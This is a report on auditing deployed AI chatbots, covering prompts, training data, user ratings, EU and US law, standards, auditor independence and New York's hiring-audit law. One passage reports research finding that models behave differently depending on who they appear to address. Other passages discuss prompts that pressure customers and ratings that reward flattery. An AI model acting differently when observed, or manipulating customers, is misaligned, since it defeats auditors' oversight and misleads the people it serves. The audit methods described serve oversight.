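Published reports often omit some of this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models. All of them described the procedure at least in general terms, but only seven included anything about the evaluators' access, and only three about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The last row records when results lapse, as both Staufer and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues recommend.

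GAO's *Requirements* divides a finding into four elements: the criteria (what should happen), the condition (what the auditors found), the cause of the difference, and its effect. A product team also needs to know how serious the finding is, who has to fix it and by when, and how the auditors will check the repair. Here are three invented findings for BankGPT:

| | Data | Prompt | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
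| **Severity** | High | High | Medium |
| **Criteria** | At most 1% of training answers may contradict the lending policy | Every prompt needs approval before it goes live | Ratings used for training must not favour answers that break the lending policy |
| **Condition** | 18 of 300 sampled answers (6%) apply an affordability rule that the bank withdrew in January | Prompt 8 ran from 20 May to 2 June without a recorded approval | Where customers did not qualify for a loan, 32 of 40 wrong answers (80%) got a thumbs-up, but only 28 of 80 correct ones (35%) |
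| **Evidence** | The sampled answers, with two reviewers' judgements | Entries 1 to 4, the saved prompts, and the release software's records | 120 conversations that employees judged without seeing the ratings |
| **Cause** | The team did not filter old transcripts by date | The release software requires approval for a new model but not for a new prompt | The training software accepts ratings without any check on the answers |
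| **Effect** | The chatbot may overstate how much customers can borrow | 3,900 conversations used the unapproved prompt, including the one in the complaint | None so far, but the next training run would reward false promises |
| **Action** | Remove the outdated answers and retrain the model | Block unapproved prompts, and check the 3,900 conversations for unsuitable suggestions | Replace customers' ratings on eligibility with employees' judgements |
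| **Owner** | Head of machine learning | Head of software releases | Chatbot product manager |
| **Deadline** | 23 October | 2 October | Before the training run on 1 November |
| **Retest** | Find no outdated answers in 300 new random records | Try to release an unapproved prompt on a test copy, and confirm that the software refuses it | Confirm that the reward favours the correct answer in 50 new pairs |

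The bank should define its severity levels before the audit, so teams can't argue about the definitions once they know the results. Here, "high" means customers may already have lost money, and "medium" means harm will follow only if a planned change goes ahead.

GAO wants auditors to show how common a problem is, and to limit their conclusions when a sample can't support a general estimate. The data finding comes from a random sample, so the auditors can estimate that about 360 of the 6,000 affordability answers are outdated, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 230 to 560. The figures in the feedback finding cover only conversations that customers chose to rate, so the auditors can't generalise them to all chatbot users.

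The retests should be as demanding as the original checks. For the data, a clean sample of 300 records is just large enough to support the 1% limit. For the prompt, the auditors try to release an unapproved version themselves, because GAO considers direct observation generally more reliable than indirect evidence.

GAO also requires a summary of the responsible officials' views. If the head of digital channels says that prompt 8 fixed an urgent fault, the auditors should include that explanation and say whether the records support it. Each finding stays open until its retest succeeds. If the bank misses a deadline, someone with the authority to accept the risk should record a waiver in the audit trail, with a reason and an expiry date.

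## Which laws and standards call for these audits?

Hardly any law in force in December 2026 requires an ordinary deployer to audit its prompts or its users' ratings. But several laws set requirements, such as having a lawful reason to train on customers' chats, that a deployer can prove it meets only with audit evidence. Standards are more specific. The most detailed instructions are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), but following them is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

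| Rule or standard | Binding on deployers now? | Data | Prompts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act:** deployers of high-risk systems | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Input data | Not named | Not named |
| **EU AI Act:** providers of high-risk systems | No, same dates | Training, validation and test data | Not named | Feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| **GDPR**, the EU's data-protection law | Yes | Any personal data | Not named | Not named, but a rating linked to a person is personal data |
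| **US drug-manufacturing rules** | Yes, for drug makers | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Voluntary | Quality and origin of data | Not named | A way for people to report harm |
| **NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile** | Voluntary | Origin of training data | Attacks through prompts | Users' reports of problems |
| **Cloud Security Alliance guidelines** | Voluntary | Training data, as part of security testing | Prompt standards and templates | Lessons from security incidents |

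### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Under the AI Act, anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is that system's provider, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model is therefore probably the chatbot's provider as well as its deployer, while the company that trained the model remains the model's provider.

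The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The retailer's returns chatbot is not one of these. BankGPT, the hypothetical mortgage chatbot, probably isn't either, because loan officers make the lending decisions. That could change if the bank used it to judge whether applicants can repay. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also consider whether the way a provider positions a product in effect promotes high-risk uses, so an auditor should read the sales material too.

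These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

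Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Omnibus does not specify how much fine-tuning or prompt editing counts as a significant change. A company that relies on the exemption needs an audit trail to prove what has and hasn't changed.

A few duties already apply to ordinary products. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. System prompts that forbid a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, like some that Lin and colleagues found, could break the law.

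Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break this ban unintentionally if such images are foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists "data cleaning" and "safe prompt design" among the possible safeguards, a rare mention of prompt-writing in legislation. The ban makes little difference to a text-only returns chatbot, but a company that offers image generation should keep evidence of its data cleaning and prompt design.

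### Input data, monitoring and logs

If the retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants, from December 2027 it will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Three other duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page overlap with an audit.

The first concerns input data. The retailer must ensure that these data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the tool's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. The Act defines input data as the data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which includes CVs and retrieved documents. Read literally, this definition also includes the system prompt, though it is hard to say what would make an instruction representative. Fine-tuning examples are training data, which the Act regulates through the provider.

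The retailer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the tool and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates illegally could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. Complaints from applicants would be an obvious source of evidence, although Article 26 does not mention user ratings.

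Finally, the retailer must keep the tool's automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them. If such a rule had applied to BankGPT, the logs from 27 May would have been available until late November, after the customer complained in September. But automatic logs may not show who approved a prompt, so keeping only what the law requires does not replace an audit trail.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

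According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to such a system, or gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

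A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets those requirements. The test does not depend on the technique, so a prompt edit could qualify and a fine-tuning run might not.

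Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several examples, most of them involving hiring:

| What the company does | Does it become a provider? |
|---|---|
| Extends a tool for ranking job applicants to internal promotions, adds staff performance records and has it analyse videos | Probably |
| Uses a tool assessed for entry-level retail jobs for all its vacancies | Unclear |
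| Retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear |
| Changes the scoring weights or the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| Builds a CV-ranking tool from a general-purpose system and a prompt template | Yes |
| Lets HR staff summarise CVs with a general-purpose assistant | Unclear |

The CV-ranking tool is the most important example for companies that don't fine-tune. The company uses a prompt template to send a job description and a batch of CVs to a rented system, which returns a ranked shortlist. Writing that prompt can have greater legal consequences than fine-tuning a returns chatbot, because it gives the system a high-risk purpose even though the company has changed no weights.

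Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Companies including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, gave support or input to the series that includes his paper. The uncertainty he describes is still real, and the Commission's guidelines on these questions were pending in June 2026.

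Schnurr argues that, because so much depends on the original assessment, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define it. A provider that plans for regular retraining, for example, may spare its customers a new assessment each time. Before changing a high-risk tool, a deployer should ask the vendor which changes its assessment covers, and an auditor should compare that list with the changes the deployer has made.

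Even a planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk and a second, whose alarm thresholds depend on those risk scores, to warn staff when patients deteriorate after surgery. The first system's vendor carries out a planned recalibration that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the new scores may make the second system's alarms less reliable. This may not count as a substantial modification of either system, so the hospital should test them together.

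When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system. It must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it doesn't have to provide this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company building the CV-ranking tool should therefore read its supplier's terms first.

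The new provider also takes on duties concerning data and feedback. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the company does not train a model, these criteria apply only to its test data. Developing a tool with prompts alone might fall under this exception, though the rented model was itself trained on data. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce the risk of what the Act calls "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence future inputs.

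Under a separate test, fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of the general-purpose model itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a typical deployer uses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify who is responsible for compliance when a change is too small to create a new model. The model's official documentation may therefore not mention the fine-tuning, and an auditor has to get that information from whoever did it.

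### Training on customers' conversations

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, whether or not a system is high-risk. It does not mention language models, but a chat linked to an identifiable customer is personal data, and so is a thumbs-down from that customer. A retailer needs a legal basis for training on either, usually consent or its own legitimate interests.

If the retailer relies on legitimate interests, it has to weigh them against the customers' interests and rights, and customers can object. Unless customers consent, it also has to show that training is compatible with its original purpose for collecting the chats. Information about health, religion or ethnicity needs a further justification. A customer who mentions a hearing problem while returning headphones has given the retailer health data without being asked.

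An auditor should check the privacy notice and ask for the written assessment supporting the company's legal basis for processing the data. The auditor can also search the training file for conversations with customers who objected. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company also needs a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks and the measures against them.

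The Omnibus makes it easier to check whether a system treats groups differently. Auditors often need to know people's ethnicity or health to do this, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They can do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also can't give other parties access, which may prevent an outside auditor from examining the records directly. For deployers, Article 4a permits this use of data but expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

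### State and banking rules in the United States

American rules depend heavily on the state and the industry. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits, but it applies to large developers of the most advanced models, not ordinary deployers. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools.

California's regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. They would not normally cover a chatbot that handles returns. The regulations concern the decision and the rights of the person affected, including notice and in many cases a right to opt out, rather than prompts or ratings. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

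Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed its start date in 2025. Legal checklists can therefore become outdated between audits. A deployer in Colorado should look up the law's current text and start date, and its audit report should record which version the auditors used.

For banks, the traditional reference is guidance on model risk that federal supervisors issued in 2011. It called for an inventory of models, ongoing monitoring, and validation by people independent of the developers. It was written for statistical models, so a bank should confirm with its supervisor what now applies to language models.

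### The Purolea warning letter

A regulator doesn't need an AI law to examine how a company uses AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, in October 2025. The company told the inspectors it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, has a section on "inappropriate use" of AI.

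The FDA objected that nobody at Purolea had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance. It cited a long-standing rule that sets out the responsibilities of a drug maker's quality control unit and does not mention AI. The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. Purolea replied that it had not known validation was a legal requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

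That reply shows why proofreading is not enough. A reviewer could have found every sentence in the AI-written procedures accurate and still not noticed that they left out process validation. To find an omission, someone has to go through the regulations and check that the documents cover each requirement. The retailer's auditors face the same problem when a model drafts a returns policy, since the draft may leave out a right that customers have by law.

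The FDA told Purolea in a letter that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses in meeting the manufacturing rules. An auditor could check this by asking for each AI-written document, along with the reviewer's name, the approval date and the requirements the reviewer checked it against. The letter does not cover the model's training data or the prompts the company used.

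Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA issues first cGMP warning letter citing AI misuse in pharmaceutical manufacturing* reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

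The case is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a well-run company. FDA inspectors also found insects and filth in Purolea's building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The FDA would probably have sent a warning letter even if Purolea had never used AI.

### ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Its controls cover the quality and origin of data, and ways for outsiders to report harm. It has no separate control for prompts, so an auditor would have to examine them under the general controls on development and operation.

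An organisation seeking certification must state which controls it applies and justify leaving out the others. An auditor would start with that statement, then ask for evidence that each control works in practice. For the data controls, the evidence could be the retailer's inventory of sources and its sampling results.

A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence and impartiality requirements for certifying firms. A deployer choosing a certifier should ask whether it meets this standard. Even then, a certificate is evidence about the organisation's procedures and does not establish that a particular chatbot gives correct answers.

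NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that groups its recommendations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends giving users a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and using their reports when evaluating the system. A profile published in 2024 adds suggestions for generative AI, such as documenting where training data came from. The framework describes results to aim for, so the auditor has to decide what evidence would be enough. For user reports, that could be a sample of complaints traced to the tests or changes that followed.

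### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its guidelines in June 2026 for auditors of companies that build applications on AI models, as most deployers in this field do. None of the other standards gives detailed instructions on prompts.

Under AIS-04, a control on secure development, auditors should confirm that the company has standards for "secure prompt construction" and for checking what users type. They then ask for sample prompt templates, approvals of AI-related releases, access logs, and the results of test attacks on the system. Another control, AIS-06, adds results from trial releases and rollback tests, and logs marked with the version in use. A company that follows the retailer's procedure for changing prompts would already have most of this evidence.

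AIS-05 includes training data among the components that a security-testing strategy should cover. AIS-04 has an item called "feedback loops", but it concerns whether developers learn from security incidents and test results, so a company could satisfy it while training its chatbot on ratings that reward flattery.

These controls cover security, so they would miss some of the worst faults in a prompt. The retailer's instruction to tell cancelling customers that stock is nearly gone could be in a secure template that was properly approved and passed its attack tests. To catch it, the auditor has to add a criterion that the guidelines' prompt controls lack, such as whether each instruction is honest and fair to customers.

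The guidelines also cover the audit itself. Under control A&A-06, auditors should check that every finding has a plan for fixing it, an owner, a status and proof of completion. A&A-02 calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. Since a prompt can change many times in a year, A&A-03 also calls for assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

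## Who reviews an audit, and how far can the review be trusted?

Several kinds of people could carry out the yearly assessment that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, or check one that someone else has done. They differ in how much they can see and whom they answer to, and therefore in what they tend to miss:

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
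| **Product team** | Everything it controls | Lowest | Knows the product best | Staff time | Faults that follow from its own assumptions |
| **Separate risk team** | Most records, on request | Some, because it has a different manager | Strong on rules, often weaker on models | Staff time | Problems the product team doesn't mention |
| **Internal audit** | Broad, if the board supports it | More, because it reports to the board | Strong on evidence, often weaker on models | Staff time, sometimes specialists' fees | Bad answers from a product whose paperwork is in order |
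| **Paid outside firm** | Whatever the contract allows | Limited by its wish to keep the client | Varies, but may know many similar products | Highest fees | Anything the client leaves out of the contract |
| **Regulator** | Potentially broad, if the law grants the powers | High | Strong on law, often short of engineers | Staff time to respond | Companies that nobody complains about |
| **Outside researchers and users** | Usually just the public product | Highest | Varies widely | Little or nothing | Causes hidden in the data or the prompt |

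The retailer could reasonably have the product team test each release and an employee with a different manager check the evidence. An outside firm is worth the money when a fault could do serious harm, as it could in BankGPT's mortgage advice.

The reviewers also need the right mix of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* on the companies that build the most advanced models. The point applies to a retailer too, because the people who understand fine-tuning and reward signals may not be the people who know the returns policy.

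Users can find problems that no specialist thought to look for. Formal bias audits focus on high-stakes decisions such as hiring, whereas *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) samples everyday activities and then examines which differences in treatment people consider most important. But a single user can't tell whether a chatbot treats other people differently.

### When the client pays the auditor

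An outside firm that the company chooses and pays has a reason to please the company, because the firm could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The firm can do this without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or testing the version of the product that performs best. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) mention a related danger called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that make a hiring tool look fair.

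Environmental auditing has had the same problem. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research on air quality that found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the firms they audited. One of those studies, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, also tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

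A single deployer can't create a central fund, but it can copy other parts of this arrangement. The board, rather than the chatbot's owner, can choose the audit firm. It can also agree a fixed fee for several years and pay a second firm to recheck a sample. It should avoid a firm that earns more from advising on the chatbot than from auditing it.

Other proposals limit how much a biased auditor can distort an audit. In accreditation, an outside body checks an audit firm's competence and impartiality, as ISO/IEC 42006 provides for firms that certify AI management systems. This can keep out unqualified firms, but clients usually still pay the firms that audit them. Published criteria make it harder for a company to shop around for an easy test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) gives an example from hiring, where the law explicitly required only a statistical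 analysis of bias. The paper's criteria also cover governance and risk assessment, because poor oversight can make the statistics unreliable.

Fixed access rights determine in advance what an auditor can see and publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial matter, and that working alongside staff was likely to lead to "cultural capture". A deployer that needs to redact a report could at least let the auditor state how many passages the deployer removed and whether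 they affect the conclusions.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Diakopoulos cites their case for adding white-box access to a model's weights, source code and training procedures, and "outside-the-box" access to the surrounding context, such as the training data.

An outsider could ask the retailer's chatbot thousands of questions about returns and deliveries without ever discovering its instruction to pressure customers who want to cancel. Someone with the system prompt would find that instruction in a minute.

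Later writers have mostly qualified the argument rather than rejected it. Diakopoulos holds that access should match the audit's purpose and take account of privacy, security and trade secrets. An auditor can use weights to check whether fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, for example, but not to find out who approved a prompt. Chiodo, in Krywko's article, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For most deployers, outside-the-box access is more valuable because they have their own records and staff but not the provider's weights.

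The reviewer needs different evidence for each of the things a deployer controls:

- **Data.** The reviewer needs the inventory, the whole file and the records that the team removed. If privacy rules prevent this, the reviewer should at least choose the random sample, because a company that chooses it can leave out the worst records. Some of the original documents are also necessary, to check that the inventory is true.

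- **Prompts.** The reviewer needs the full text that the model receives, including tool descriptions and retrieved passages, along with every earlier version and its approval. The reviewer should also be able to run a copy of the product with individual lines removed.

- **Feedback.** The reviewer needs the raw ratings, with dates and coded account numbers, and the conversations that the system discarded. A summary such as "85% positive" conceals both who rated and what went missing. If the company trains on the ratings, the reviewer also needs the formula for the reward, the weight of each signal, and the model versions from before and after training.

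*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes restricted data access and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor as common obstacles. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that even New York's law on hiring audits largely lets the auditor or a standards body decide how to access a system and what evidence to collect.

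An auditor with full access may still not see how a model normally behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, found that advanced models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An auditor should do some testing through an ordinary customer account and compare the results with logs of real conversations.

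### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what happens when a law requires deployers to commission audits. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, whether or not the software uses a language model. The city has enforced it since July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

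An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure.

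In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not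 apply to them.

Employers' discretion probably made the published results look better too. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the fine for posting nothing.

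Suppose employers audit 100 tools, and half have a ratio below 0.8. If they publish 40 of the 50 good results but only two of the 50 bad ones, about 95% of the published audits will look acceptable. Someone who read only those would overestimate how fair the tools are.

### Weaknesses in the published figures

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many applicants had not stated their race or sex. Cen and Alur note that the rules do not let auditors infer this information, so the calculations leave these applicants out.

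Leaving out applicants who did not state their sex can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If those 40 were 15 men, nine of whom advanced, and 25 women, five of whom advanced, the true rates are 59/115 for men and 47/125 for women, and the ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often put a tool below 0.8.

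For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

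Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors posting each new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. They recommend a central public archive and a standard format.

### What the state comptroller found

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, but job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work. He said in a statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

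The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations are only potential because the comptroller, too, would need to know how each employer used its software. Even so, the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

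A company can create the same problem internally if each product's owner decides whether the product needs an audit. It should keep a list of every product that uses a model, and have someone other than the owner make that decision and record the reason for any exemption. Otherwise its managers will see good audit results without knowing how many products nobody examined.

### Failures that get past testing

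Even a company that tests carefully will miss some faults. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites a VentureBeat survey from October 2026 in which 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures. About half of those failures reached customers. The 24% of respondents who let agents change live systems without human review reported far more such failures. That doesn't prove that human review prevents failures, because those companies may also release more changes.

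The survey does not represent all companies. Plumb (2026) explains in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the July and August rounds used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August round had 140 respondents. If VentureBeat recruited the same way in October, people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, or companies that take testing seriously may be over-represented.

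Results from different months also vary too much to give a reliable rate. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one failure that affected customers. In October the equivalent figure was probably around 21%, half of the 42%. Such a large real improvement in two months is unlikely, so differences in the respondents or the questions probably explain much of the drop. The 42% is a share of respondents, not releases, so a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as one with 50 failures in 500.

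Faults can also appear when a company changes its model between audits, and a yearly audit could easily miss such a change. In another VentureBeat survey from October, of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live product within the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 45% of this group either had to rework the product because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

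### Testing the audit itself

A second reviewer can check an audit by repeating part of it. BankGPT's auditors found that 18 of 300 training answers used a withdrawn lending rule. A second reviewer could reread 60 of the 282 answers they accepted, mixed with some they rejected so that the first verdict isn't obvious. If 3 of the 60 turn out to be faulty, or 5%, the auditors probably missed about 14 of the 282. The fault rate across all 300 answers would then be about 11% instead of 6%. This estimate is rough because 60 answers is a small sample, and the true fault rate among the accepted answers could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

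The second reviewer should also draw a new random sample from the full file. If the new sample contains far more faults than the first, someone may have chosen the first one to look good.

Planting known faults can show how many an auditor misses, including faults that a second reviewer would also overlook in a repeat audit. Suppose someone adds 20 wrong answers to a copy of the training file and the auditor finds 15 of them, along with 45 real faults. The auditor's recall is about 75%, so the file probably contains about 45 / 0.75 = 60 real faults. With only 20 planted faults, recall could be from about 51% to 91%, and the real total from about 50 to 90. If the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones, the test will also overestimate the auditor's recall.

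Two independent reviewers can produce a similar estimate without planted faults. If the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the second found 60% of the first reviewer's 30. If the second also found 60% of all the faults, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The reviewers found 36 between them, so about four remain. More will remain if some faults are hard for everyone to see, such as answers based on a policy change that neither reviewer has heard about.

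The same approach works for prompts and feedback. A tester could add a line to the prompt in a copy of the retailer's product, telling the chatbot to exaggerate delivery delays, and see whether the prompt review catches it. For ratings, the tester could create accounts that all praise the same false claim, then check whether the filters remove their ratings before training.

Kota recommends planting "canaries", which are synthetic records that should never appear outside a particular place. To test whether the retailer respects customers' choices about training, an auditor could open a test account, have a conversation, opt out, and then have a nearly identical one. Because an on-screen message confirming the opt-out is not enough evidence, the auditor then looks for both conversations in the training file and every copy or export. The second conversation should be in none of these files,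 and the first should be wherever the stated policy allows.

The check should include any models trained on the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum, a photo app, had misled users about keeping their pictures after they deactivated their accounts. The FTC's order required the company to delete that content and the models and algorithms developed from it.

The person who plants faults should keep a list of them outside the system, tell one senior manager, and block any release or training run until every planted fault has been removed.
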